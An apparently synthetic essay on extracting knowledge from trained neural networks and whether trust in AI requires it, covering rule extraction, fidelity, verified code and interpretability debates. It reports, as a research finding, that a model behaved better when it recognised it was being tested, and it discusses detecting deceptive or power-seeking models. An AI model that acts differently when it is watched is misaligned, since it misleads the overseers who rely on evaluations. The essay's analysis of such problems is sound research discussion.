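# Knowledge extraction as a route to trustworthy AI: requirements and open problems

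## What it means to extract knowledge from a trained network

Knowledge extraction means producing an explicit description of what a trained neural network has learned. A neural network is a computer model that learns a task from examples and stores what it learns as a large collection of numbers. The extracted description may be a set of if-then rules, a decision tree, a program, a catalogue of concepts or a list of facts, as long as a person or a checking program can read it and work with it. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, describes a cycle in which one algorithm translates explicit symbols and logic into a network and another extracts a symbolic description from a trained network. Researchers extract knowledge for several reasons, including the belief that nobody should trust a network until someone has extracted and checked its knowledge. They define "knowledge" in different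 ways, and their methods examine different parts of the network.

### Where a network keeps what it has learned

A network consists of simple processing units in layers. The units of the input layer take on values that represent the case at hand, for instance the pixels of an image. The output layer gives the answer, and between the two lie one or more hidden layers. Every connection between units has a weight, a number that fixes how strongly one unit affects the next, and every unit has a bias, which makes it more or less inclined to switch on whatever it receives. The value that a unit takes for a particular input is its activation. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, writes the computation in two steps. Unit *i* multiplies the activation *a* of each unit *j* that feeds it by the weight *w* of the connection, adds up the results, and adds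 its bias θ:

net_i = Σ_j w_ij a_j + θ_i

It then passes this sum through a transfer function. A common choice is the logistic function, a_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−net_i)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Training adjusts a network's weights and biases. An algorithm repeatedly measures the network's error on examples, calculates how that error would change if each weight or bias moved slightly, and shifts them all a little in the direction that lowers it. Once training ends, the weights stay the same for every input, whereas activations exist only while the network processes an input and change with each one. The network's layout, transfer functions, weights and biases together make up everything it has learned, but they contain no written rules or definitions.

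In a very small network one can still work the rules out by hand. Craven's example has five inputs, each true (1) or false (0), and a single output unit that switches on when its sum exceeds zero. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9, so the inputs must contribute more than 9 between them. Without the first input the others reach 8 at most, so the first must be true. Given that, the output is on in exactly these cases:

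- x1, x2 and x3 are true;
- x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false;
- x1 and x3 are true and x5 is false.

More briefly, the unit switches on when x1 is true and at least two of the conditions "x2 true", "x3 true" and "x5 false" hold. The fourth input makes no difference. This description is exact, because the 8 of 32 possible input combinations that satisfy it are the same 8 that switch the unit on.

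Knowledge is harder to extract from larger networks. The networks Craven had in mind had hundreds or thousands of weights and biases, while a large language model (a network that learns from text to predict the next word) has billions. Hidden layers add to the difficulty because the effect of one input can depend on the values of the others, so the same feature can push the answer up in one case and down in another. Reading the weights one at a time then reveals little. It is also often unclear what a hidden unit represents.

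### One unit per concept, or many

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) observed in *Distributed Representations* that the simplest way to represent things in a network is to use one computing element for each. They called this a local representation; the usual adjective is "localist". If trained networks worked like this throughout, extraction would largely be a matter of finding which unit represented "dog" and which represented "wolf".

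Individual hidden units mostly do not correspond to features that mean something to a person. Such a feature is often a pattern of activation across many hidden units, each of which takes part in many such patterns. This is called a distributed representation. Suppose that four units respond to a dog with the activations 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, to a wolf with 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, and to a sofa with 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. No single unit identifies the dog, and the third is active for all three. The dog is represented by the pattern across all four units.

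Ordinary training lowers the error and does not reward a network for giving each concept its own unit, so concepts can end up sharing units. Sharing also lets a network represent more concepts with the same number of units. Ten on-off units can represent ten concepts at one unit each, but they can form 1,024 different patterns. Similar things can also have similar patterns, so part of what the network learns about dogs carries over to wolves.

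*Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2020) distinguishes localist representations, in which each concept has its own identifier, from distributed ones, in which a concept is a vector of continuous values. The symbol "dog" is the same wherever it occurs, and one can put it into a rule or replace it with a variable, whereas a vector can be more or less close to the dog pattern. Extracting symbols from a network therefore requires deciding which patterns to name and where each one ends, and those decisions can lose information.

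Language models use both identifiers and vectors. Each word or word fragment enters the model as an identifier, its number in a fixed vocabulary, which the model immediately converts into a vector. The output is converted back into words. d'Avila Garcez warns against concluding from the words in the input and output that the computation in between is symbolic.

### What goes into an extraction method and what comes out

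An extraction method can use the weights, the activations, or only the network's answers to queries. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and kept the field's older names for the main approaches. Decompositional methods derive rules for each hidden and output unit, then combine them into rules that link inputs to outputs. Pedagogical methods supply inputs and record the network's answers without examining its internals. Eclectic methods examine the units but produce rules that link inputs to outputs directly.

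The choice hardly matters for Craven's five-input network, because someone who had never seen the weights could try all 32 inputs and arrive at the same rules. With 50 true-or-false inputs there are more than a thousand trillion combinations, so a method that relies on queries can test only a sample. Using activations is an intermediate option, in which an analyst runs many inputs through the network, records how the hidden units respond, and looks for patterns that correlate with some property of the input. In practice the choice often depends on access, because a company that offers its model only over the internet may give outsiders nothing except answers. An analyst can also ask a language model about itself in plain language, but the reply is another output and may be wrong.

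The output varies just as much. Baron's early survey in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* covered rules like those of an expert system (a program that reasons from hand-written rules), automata and numerical information. An automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and a table of moves between them. d'Avila Garcez adds decision trees, graphs, computer programs and logic programs. He also counts the smaller "student" network produced by distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. This is a borderline case because the student's knowledge is still in its weights, though there are fewer of them, and he considers distillation without an explicit description to be of limited use for explanation.

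d'Avila Garcez and Lamb liken extraction to a decompiler, a tool that turns machine code back into a program people can read. The comparison is helpful up to a point. Compiled code usually had a readable original, which the decompiler tries to approximate. A network that learned from data never had one. Several quite different descriptions may fit it equally well, and there is no source text to settle which is right.

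### Four things called knowledge

Much of the early literature is about input-output regularities, statements of the form "whenever the input is like this, the network's output is that". In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun trained a network to calculate the position of a robot arm from its joint angles, in order to distinguish safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. According to one of the rules he extracted, the position is safe if the second joint angle is at most 90.5 degrees and the third is at most 27.3 degrees. This rule describes the network's output for a whole region of inputs, but not how the network computes it.

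A network's algorithm is the series of steps by which it turns an input into an output. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb use the example of a network that receives pictures of two handwritten digits and returns their sum. The network might recognise each digit and then add, or it might have something closer to a stored answer for each of the hundred possible pairs. The input-output regularity is the same in both cases, so no number of correct sums can show with certainty which algorithm the network uses. One has to look inside, for example by finding the activations that seem to represent the first digit, altering them, and seeing whether the sum changes as addition would require.

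Concepts are the categories and relations a network uses to process its inputs. For example, a network might learn from images the concept "container", which relates a violin case to the violin. Extracting a concept means finding the unit, or more often the pattern of activation, that represents it. A concept by itself is neither true nor false. A network can represent "container" well and still misjudge whether a particular case contains a violin.

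Facts and beliefs are claims. For example, a language model may have learned the fact that Stevie Wonder is the singer of "Superstition". d'Avila Garcez uses this fact in a two-step question, "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" A model might correctly name the singer and Stevie Wonder's mother when asked separately, but still fail to answer the combined question. In that case it has the facts but lacks a reliable algorithm for combining them. Calling a claim a belief need not imply that the model has a mind. Researchers tend to use the word when the claim may be false, or when they want to know whether the model relies on it in other answers or merely repeats a familiar sentence.

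The boundaries between the four senses are loose. For example, an automaton extracted from a network that processes sequences can be a summary of the network's answers or a claim about its internal steps, depending on what the researcher has checked. It helps to know which sense an author means, because evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

### True of the network and true of the world

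An extracted rule can describe the network correctly and still be wrong about the world. Thrun's method proves that its rules describe the network exactly, and the rule about the two joint angles covers 17.1 percent of all arm positions. But the network learned the arm's geometry from 8,192 examples and is a good but imperfect model of it. If it wrongly classified one of those positions as safe, the rule would contain the same error, and the arm would hit the table. Thrun reports no such accident, but his proof could not exclude one. Similarly, the statement "this model treats Sydney as the capital of Australia" may accurately describe a model's belief, although the capital is Canberra.

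*Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) makes the distinction precise with three functions. Let h(x) be the right answer for an input x, f_N(x) the network's answer, and f_R(x) the answer that follows from the extracted rules. The rules are true of the network where f_R(x) = f_N(x) and true of the world where f_R(x) = h(x). Their fidelity is the share of test cases that meet the first condition, and their accuracy is the share that meet the second. Where the network makes a mistake, f_N(x) and h(x) differ, so the rules cannot match both.

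Which of these is better depends on what the rules are for. Several researchers had found that their extracted rules did better on new cases than the networks they came from. This is useful to someone who wants an accurate and readable classifier, a goal Zhou called rule extraction *using* neural networks. Someone who wants to understand the network itself, which is rule extraction *for* neural networks, should be uneasy about the same result, because rules that outperform the network do not describe how it behaves. d'Avila Garcez places his own work in the second category, saying that extraction tries to make sense of the network and that representing the real world is a much harder task.

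It is still easy to confuse a rule about the world with a rule about the network. One of his examples is a network that learns from images which of two handwritten digits is greater. The hope is to extract the rule that this relation is transitive, so that if one digit is greater than a second, and the second is greater than a third, the first is greater than the third. Written with variables, the rule holds for all numbers. But the evidence that the network follows it comes from a finite set of images, and an oddly drawn 7 might be enough to produce an exception. A rule can therefore also be true of the world and false of the network. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb suggest that once one has a simple formula for what a network computes, the network is arguably superfluous. That may be so if the formula replaces the network, but if the network stays in use, its exceptions to the formula still matter.

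### A short history

Zhou traces rule extraction to the end of the 1980s, when Stephen Gallant built expert systems with a neural network as the knowledge base and wrote a routine that extracted rules to explain their conclusions. Much more work followed in the 1990s. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, extracted rules from networks for problems in molecular biology. Other groups extracted automata from networks that process sequences, and Craven's Trepan algorithm built decision trees by querying a trained network. Publications then declined, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues attribute to a possible loss of interest in neural networks generally, but have increased again in recent years along with concern about opaque models. Neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and logic, took shape around the turn of the century and kept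 extraction as part of its programme. Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations, developed largely separately. Its researchers first studied image classifiers and then, from the early 2020s, increasingly language models. They look for features and circuits more often than for logical rules. Others have studied which facts language models have learned and where in the weights they are stored. D'Avila Garcez, writing in December 2025, doubts that anyone can extract the knowledge of a whole large language model, and proposes working on small parts of a network during training.

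## Why trust is said to require extraction

D'Avila Garcez's doubts about large language models matter outside his own field largely because some researchers hold that nobody has good grounds to rely on a network until someone has extracted and checked what it has learned. On this view, extraction is necessary for trust. One could also hold that it is sufficient, so that a good extracted description is enough to establish trust, or only that it is useful, because it adds to the evidence from testing and other methods. It is easy to mistake usefulness for necessity, because when extraction exposes a fault, it can seem that no other method would have found it.

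There are two main arguments that trust requires extraction. One concerns people who make decisions based on a machine's advice, and the other concerns machines that may become more capable than people. An extracted description would have to meet quite different requirements for each argument.

### The decision maker who is not in control

d'Avila Garcez and Lamb presented what one might call the control argument in 2020, in a short note on explainable AI. It runs roughly as follows:

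1. Systems that support decisions process far more data than an expert can examine in the time available, so they select what the expert sees.
2. An expert who sees only a selection, and cannot question the system about it, will feel less and less able to overrule its recommendations.
3. To stay in control, the expert must be able to ask for the reasons behind a recommendation and to reject them.
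4. Those reasons are worth having only if they describe the model that made the recommendation, so the explanation must have high fidelity.
5. Only knowledge extraction supplies such reasons.
6. Therefore, without extraction, the decision maker is not in control.

Premise 5 is largely implicit. They are more explicit about what control would involve: the user can accept both the outcome and the rationale, accept the outcome but not the rationale, or reject the outcome. For example, a radiologist might agree that a scan shows pneumonia but object that the rule behind the verdict refers to a label in the corner of the image. A user who is given only a score can't accept the outcome while rejecting the rationale.

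Premise 4 is included because an explanation can be clear and convincing without describing the model in question. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb complain that many recent explanation methods no longer measure fidelity. They single out LIME, a popular tool that explains one decision at a time, and report that its explanations can have very low fidelity.

Their main example of what extraction can reveal is bias. After the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, many companies removed protected variables such as gender and race from their systems as a precaution. Other variables, known as proxies, carry much of the same information. Suppose that a lender's network has learned to refuse women more often than men with the same income. If gender is among the inputs, an extracted rule may name it and so expose the bias. If the lender deletes gender and retrains the network, it may learn to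 rely on part-time work and career breaks instead. The refusals stay much the same but no rule mentions gender, so the deletion can hide a bias that extraction would have revealed.

The example also shows why premise 5 is hard to defend. A lender that keeps gender out of the network but records it separately can compare refusal rates for similar men and women, and will find the disparity without extracting any rules. The comparison does not show which inputs are responsible, and an extracted rule would help a great deal in identifying them. Even then, someone has to know that career breaks are more common among women, which the rule would not show.

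d'Avila Garcez and Lamb prefer extraction methods with a proof of soundness, but they note that soundness normally requires an exponential amount of computation, so in practice a measure of fidelity may be all that is available. Fidelity is measured on a sample of cases, so anyone who relies on it is relying on a statistical test, and would have trouble rejecting statistical testing of the network itself as too weak.

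### Large rule bases and single cases

A large rule base may be no easier to understand than a large network. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb raise this objection themselves and accept that it may be right about the model as a whole. They reply that in individual cases a rule base provides a trace, or proof history, that shows why an outcome followed. If the lender's network yields 10,000 rules, nobody will read them all, but the refusal of one application might follow from three, and the applicant can dispute each of them. The corresponding record for the network would be a complete list of which units switched on and how strongly, which would not help the applicant.

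This reply works for single cases, but a trace does not show what the other 9,997 rules would do to the next applicant, and questions about bias or safety are usually about all applicants. The trace also inherits any errors in the rules. If they agree with the network on 95 percent of cases, the trace leads to a different answer from the network's for one applicant in twenty. A symbolic form does not guarantee clarity either. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, consist entirely of readable conditions, yet d'Avila Garcez and Lamb cite them as models that people find opaque. A long rule base may be more useful to a checking program than to a human reader, because the program can search 10,000 rules for a forbidden combination in moments.

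By December 2025, d'Avila Garcez was describing extraction as the main bottleneck in scaling up neurosymbolic AI, and extraction from large language models as "a daunting task, if not impossible". Together with premise 5, this would mean that nobody can be in control of a decision that rests on a language model's advice. He does not draw that conclusion, and looks for ways around the problem. He thinks networks trained on both text and images are more promising, because text and images can each help to ground an explanation of the other. He also proposes extracting knowledge during training, which may help developers, but someone deciding whether to rely on a finished model cannot use this method.

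He sets a demanding standard for trust. In the abstract of a July 2025 keynote, published in the seminar report *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI* by Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues, he wrote that one bad hallucination (a falsehood that a model makes up) is enough to destroy trust for a long time. That is probably true of many users, but it is a claim about when people do trust a system, while the control argument is about when they should.

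### Verified code in place of the network

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, start from a more hostile setting. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they expect to surpass the best human experts, including the best hackers, and which may be malicious or under the control of someone who is. What one might call the proof argument goes like this:

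1. A sufficiently capable adversary will find and exploit any way to violate a safety requirement.
2. If no proof exists that a system meets the requirement, then a way to violate it exists.
3. Neural networks such as language models are too messy inside for easy formal verification.
4. Networks are powerful because they learn well, not because they are opaque, so ordinary code can do what they have learned to do without loss of performance.
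5. AI will soon be able to extract what networks have learned, write it as code, and prove that the code meets a specification written by people.
6. Therefore the only guaranteed route to safe AGI is to extract what networks have learned and run only code that comes with a proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro see two ways to obtain the code. A language model could write it directly, much as a scientist writes down a formula for how objects fall. They worry that a model may need AGI-level intelligence to turn all of its knowledge into code, in which case the method would come too late. Alternatively, a second AI could use mechanistic interpretability to examine the first one's network and convert what it finds into code.

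Either way, the code replaces the network. Fidelity, which was essential to the control argument, is no longer required: the code may differ from the network to any degree, provided that it does the job and meets the specification. This is close to what Zhou called rule extraction using neural networks, in which the network is a means of finding a good program. Because the code need not match the network, even a successful proof argument would not show how far to trust the networks already in use.

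### When no proof exists

Premise 2 rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A "model" is any structure that satisfies the axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computer has a finite number of states, and infer that a safety property without a proof must have a violation.

The inference holds for a finite machine with a complete description. A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2^*n* states, some of which can be marked as forbidden. One can list the starting state, then every state the machine can reach from it in one step under any input, then every state it can reach from those, and so on until no new states appear. This process must end because the number of states is finite. Either the final list contains a forbidden state, and the path to it is a violation, or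 the list is a proof of safety.

The list can be too long to write out. Just 300 bits, less than 40 bytes, have about 2 × 10^90 possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A proof that handles many states at once may be much shorter. In Craven's five-input network, the short sum showing that the unit needs its first input covers all 16 cases in which that input is false. But the theorem guarantees only that a proof exists, not that it is short. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that in resolution, a standard method of automated proof, some simple true statements have only exponentially long proofs.

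People who search for a proof that a system is safe without finding one cannot conclude that a violation exists. One may exist, but they may also have missed a short proof, or the system may be safe for reasons that would take longer than the age of the universe to write out. An adversary can exploit the system only if there is a violation. Tegmark and Omohundro recognize this gap, since they distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one in which people have very high confidence that it is. They argue that an adversary can manipulate beliefs and fabricate evidence, whereas a short program can check a proof. This argument seems to support a weaker premise, that people have no guarantee until someone finds a proof. That premise is correct, but it leaves open how often people need a guarantee.

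A proof also covers only what the formal model includes. Even if one proves that the controller of an electronic lock never opens the door without a valid key, a burglar can still take the door off its hinges. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proofs to hardware for this reason. The open problems they list include bounding the error from treating a physical device as a computation, building sensors whose accuracy one can prove, and proving that a device would detect every physically possible form of tampering. If the model leaves something out, the real system can violate a property that was validly proved for the model, as could happen with Thrun's robot arm.

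The specification can also fail to capture what its designers want. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that sees three images of handwritten digits and has to label them so that the first two add up to the third. It can satisfy this requirement by labelling every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0. A proof of compliance would be valid, but it would not show that the network can read digits. The designers of a digit reader would notice the problem at once, but a requirement such as "do not drive humanity extinct" leaves far more room for such mistakes. Tegmark and Omohundro set that requirement aside in favour of easier cases such as computer security.

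### Is there a compact description to extract?

Premise 4 makes extraction look feasible. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks learn better than other methods because they are differentiable, which lets training lower the error in small steps. A search through all possible Python programs can't proceed this way. Once training ends, the advantage disappears, and a network is just one way among others to carry out a computation.

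Code can trivially replace a network without loss, because the multiplications, additions and transfer functions of any network are already a program that can be rewritten in another language. But a program with billions of unexplained constants is as hard to prove things about as the network was. The proof argument needs code that performs equally well and is also short or well organised enough to verify, and the point about differentiability does not establish that such code exists. Opacity may not be what makes networks powerful, but it could be a by-product of what does. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives a reason to think so in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He traces much of the difficulty of reading language models to concepts that share neurons, and this sharing also lets the models learn more.

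Some of what networks learn does have a compact description. Amodei describes how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Activity representing Dallas triggers activity representing Texas, which together with "capital" leads to Austin. A single procedure of this kind could handle many cities. Tegmark and Omohundro mention similar findings of recurring circuits and of networks that researchers can sometimes break into modules.

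Other results are less encouraging. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb report that when researchers stack simple networks into a deeper one and extract rules from each layer, the combined rules may lose accuracy at every stage. They take this as a sign that what the network learned was less modular than hoped. Anthropic extracted more than 30 million concepts, which it calls features, from a medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more. Reading 30 million labels at one per second would take almost a year without a break. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, and that the approximation error of a leading method shows no sign of going away.

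How briefly a network's knowledge can be stated probably depends on the kind of knowledge. A network that has learned addition, or the motion of falling objects, has learned something that people can already state in a line. A language model has also learned countless things that follow from no general rule, such as who sang "Superstition", and a description of those cannot be much shorter than a list of them, though the list would at least be searchable. A model's judgement, for instance about which of two arguments is better, is a harder case, and nobody has shown that it can be reduced to anything shorter than the weights.

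### Other ways to earn trust

Both arguments also depend on the claim that the alternatives fail. The most familiar alternative is testing, as in medicine. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme with drug approval, in which a company has to prove to regulators that a product is safe. But that proof consists largely of trials on samples of patients, and regulators have approved drugs such as lithium without an agreed account of how they work. One can test a network in the same way. If it fails on each independent case with probability *p*, it passes *n* cases in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so 3,000 cases without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. The same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million cases without a failure.

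The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble those the network will meet in use. This assumption can fail for language models because, unlike a drug, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Google DeepMind's team describes an example from Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 percent, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activation associated with being under evaluation and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Testing alone had given a misleading result, which access to the model's internals partly corrected. The researchers did this with one concept, obtained by comparing a single pair of prompts, and without anything close to a full description of the model.

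Another option is to avoid opaque models. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She pointed out that an explanation that agrees with a model 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, and that an explanation that always agreed would make the model unnecessary. She also denied that readable models are generally less accurate. On data from Florida, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in American courts.

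Her objection is strong when the inputs are already meaningful quantities, such as age. It is weaker for images and text, where a system must first derive concepts such as "pedestrian" from raw data such as pixels. Marra and colleagues discuss systems in which a network recognises named concepts and explicit rules determine the output from them. People can inspect the rules, but the rules do not explain how the network recognised the concepts. A driving system might learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, since it must stop for both. The mistake would go unnoticed until someone reused the concepts in an ambulance, which may pass a red light but must still stop for pedestrians. Google DeepMind's team sees some progress on inherently interpretable language models but no sign that they will become cheap enough for the most advanced systems.

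Some properties of a network can also be proved without extracting anything. The observation about Craven's first input is a small proof of this kind, which uses the weights and bias directly. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that does this for larger networks, and used it to prove properties of networks with 300 hidden units each for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Proof therefore doesn't always require extraction. The proof argument needs only the narrower premise that language models are too messy to prove things about directly, which is more plausible, given that they are many millions of times larger. Katz's method also relied on inputs with a clear meaning, such as the distance and angle of another aircraft, whereas no one can write down a formula that picks out every image containing a pedestrian.

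Checking what a system produces may be enough. An AI that writes mathematical proofs can be completely opaque if a reliable program checks each proof. Marra and colleagues describe an equivalent for systems that act, called shielding, in which an explicit layer checks each proposed action against a specification and can repair or reject it. The guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the environment, and shielding requires more computation as the shield has to look further ahead. Tegmark and Omohundro also accept this route, writing that even inscrutable systems can be required to supply a safety proof for each action they recommend, and that people can check the proof whether or not they trust its source. On their own account, then, the proof is indispensable and extraction is one way of getting it.

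They could reply that some actions are harmless one at a time but dangerous in combination, or that no one can specify in advance what harmful advice looks like. Both are real limits on checking outputs, but the second limits verified code just as much, because that code also needs a specification.

### Necessary for what?

Whether extraction is necessary therefore depends on what people want to trust a network to do. It is clearly unnecessary for a program that proposes proofs. For a loan model, testing and readable alternatives can provide much of the assurance needed, and extraction is most useful for finding the cause of a fault. The strongest argument that extraction is necessary concerns situations that nobody can test or specify beforehand, such as when a very capable model gets an opportunity its testers never gave it. An accurate general description of the model would be most valuable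 there, but no one has produced one for such a model.

Few people claim that extraction is enough to establish trust. A faithful description may show that a network is biased or dangerous, which is a reason not to trust it. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb add that rules alone may not be enough even for a sound network, because users also need to know how confident the network is. A digit classifier shown a picture of a cat should give very low confidence to every digit from 0 to 9, but rules for telling digits apart may not cover cats. Tegmark and Omohundro also want secure hardware that will not run unproven code, and agreed rules about what to prove.

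### The dispute over interpretability

The claim that trust requires extraction seems most plausible for deception, which became the subject of a public disagreement in 2025. Amodei argued that a model's outward behaviour is unreliable evidence about deceit, since deceit is the behaviour in question. He compared relying on it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He wants interpretability to work like an MRI scan, with a high probability of finding tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with many other problems. He would "bet strongly" on reaching this within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He also called it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work.

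Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once agreed that interpretability offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) explains why he changed his mind. He expects no current line of research to give high reliability for superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability. He suspects that people rightly point out the flaws of behavioural tests but don't hold interpretability to the same standard, which he calls an "isolated demand for rigor". Interpretability tools also make errors, and finding a deceptive mechanism is much easier than showing that there is none, because a search could have missed it. He would combine interpretability with behavioural methods, such as reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, or setting traps that tempt it to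 reveal its intentions. These methods fail in different ways, so together they may catch more than any one alone.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Amodei wrote that interpretability was "not an all-or-nothing matter" and that a scan would work alongside other techniques, and Nanda later added a note that "the only reliable path" was a stronger claim than Amodei had explicitly made. Both think interpretability is useful, but they disagree about how reliable it can become, and so about how much safety should depend on it.

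A reader of Nanda's post suggested a way to avoid proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. This is the proof argument's idea of replacement on a smaller scale. Another reader answered that existing explanations account for about 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of a model they address. A further reply suggested that a reconstruction could still contain the behaviour it was supposed to exclude, because its components might not mean quite what researchers think they mean.

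*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) had already claimed that whatever one hopes to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. Google DeepMind's team took a milder view in December 2025, giving up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and proposing to judge methods by whether they help with specific tasks, as in the Sonnet 4.5 case. Leo Gao defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He pointed to progress in finding simpler and more rigorously faithful circuits, and argued that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on in a model. One reader objected that AI systems inherit much of reality's great detail, and that no human mind can hold it all.

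Marra and colleagues, writing from within neurosymbolic AI, restated the more modest position in 2026. They value explanations for diagnosing failures, improving systems and working out when reliance is justified, but they write that explanations may be optional where people already trust a model enough. This assumes that trust can have sources other than explanations, which premise 5 of the control argument denies.

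## What trustworthiness means when it has to be tested

Marra and colleagues suggest that explanations are optional wherever people already trust a model enough, but "enough" could mean that people feel confident or that they have good reason to. The difference matters because trust is a person's attitude to a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system, and either can exist without the other. People may trust a chatbot that invents its references, and distrust a diagnostic program that makes fewer mistakes than their doctor. Surveys of users measure only whether they trust a system, so testing whether it is trustworthy requires examining the system itself.

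Michel–Delétie and Sarker (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, call a system trustworthy if people can rely on it for high-stakes decisions with little or no supervision. This description is sensible, but testing a system against it requires knowing what the system is supposed to do, on which inputs, and how close to failure it may come.

### Trust in a contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in terms of contracts, which are explicit or implicit commitments about a model's behaviour, such as "diagnoses pneumonia correctly" or "does not discriminate by race". On this account, a person trusts a model when they believe it will keep to some contract and accept being vulnerable to what it does. The model is trustworthy to that contract if it is capable of keeping it. A model can be trustworthy to one contract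 and not to another, so we have to name the contract before we can judge whether the model is trustworthy.

Trust is warranted, in their terms, if the model's trustworthiness causes it. This suggests testing trust by measuring how much people trust the model, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If their trust hasn't changed, it was unwarranted. Suppose users trust a program because it has a polished interface. Even if the program is excellent, their trust is unwarranted, because they would also trust a much worse program with the same interface.

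Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, such as a long record in use or good results on a test set. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning. The user must understand how the model really reaches its decisions, and that process must match the user's idea of good reasoning. Knowledge extraction can help users understand the process, but it cannot teach them what good reasoning is. For example, a layperson may fully understand a small decision tree for a specialist medical task but have no way of telling whether it is any good.

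Extraction can also enlarge the set of contracts that a model can satisfy. Suppose a classifier is right half the time, no better than chance. An extracted description reveals that it is right for 90 percent of applicants from cities and 10 percent of those from the countryside, with equal numbers of each. The network hasn't changed, but a loan officer can now rely on it for city applicants. Jacovi and colleagues use a similar case to argue that trusting a model to be correct means knowing where it is correct.

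### Near misses

A system may succeed often even though it could easily have failed each time. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that trustworthiness requires safety, a term from the theory of knowledge. An outcome is safe if it could not easily have failed to occur, whereas reliability, as he uses the term, requires only a high probability of success. A parachute with a design flaw might open 99 percent of the time and yet come close to failing on every jump. Similarly, someone who concludes from the long odds that their lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right but does not know it, because they would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. They would know it if they read the result in a respected newspaper.

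Pritchard claims that generative AI is reliable but unsafe. It produces accurate answers by default because it was trained to imitate expert responses, but it is indifferent to the truth, so it can easily produce false answers too. His evidence is that models invent facts and sources, then readily withdraw them when challenged, and that tiny changes to an image can make a model misdescribe it. He also denies that generative AI can deserve the kind of trust people place in each other. A trustworthy informant has to believe what they tell you, and in his view current systems believe nothing, so relying on them is like relying on a thermometer.

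The parachute is a poor example of the difference between safety and reliability, because a 1 percent chance of death is reason enough not to jump. Pritchard notes that skydivers carry a second parachute so that they could not easily be left without one, but if each fails independently 1 percent of the time, the second also cuts the chance of disaster to one in 10,000. The lottery is a much better example. Pritchard's verdict on generative AI is also very broad. A model that invents legal cases may still be stable on simple arithmetic, and the study he cites on altered images, by Su and colleagues in 2019, concerned image classifiers rather than generative models. He does accept that people can gain knowledge from generative AI if they check its output, but not by trusting it alone.

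He does not offer a test for safety, but one can test it approximately by rephrasing a question, altering a few pixels or running the model again, and counting how often a correct answer becomes wrong. Someone still has to decide which changes are small enough to count. An extracted rule can help by showing how close an input is to the limit of what the rule guarantees, which a count of correct answers would not reveal. Thrun's rule for the robot arm covers third joint angles up to 27.3 degrees, so an arm at 27.2 degrees is only a tenth of a degree from that limit.

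### A property over stated inputs

Wing (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, adapts a notation from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. The traditional task is to show

M ⊨ P

which means that the system M satisfies the property P. For example, M may be a program whose parts wait for one another, and P the property that they never all wait forever. If the result depends on the surroundings, one adds a description E of the environment and shows E, M ⊨ P. For a model that has learned from data, Wing proposes

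D, M ⊨ P

where D describes the data, including data that the model has not yet seen. P might be accuracy, fairness or robustness, meaning that small changes to the input do not change the output.

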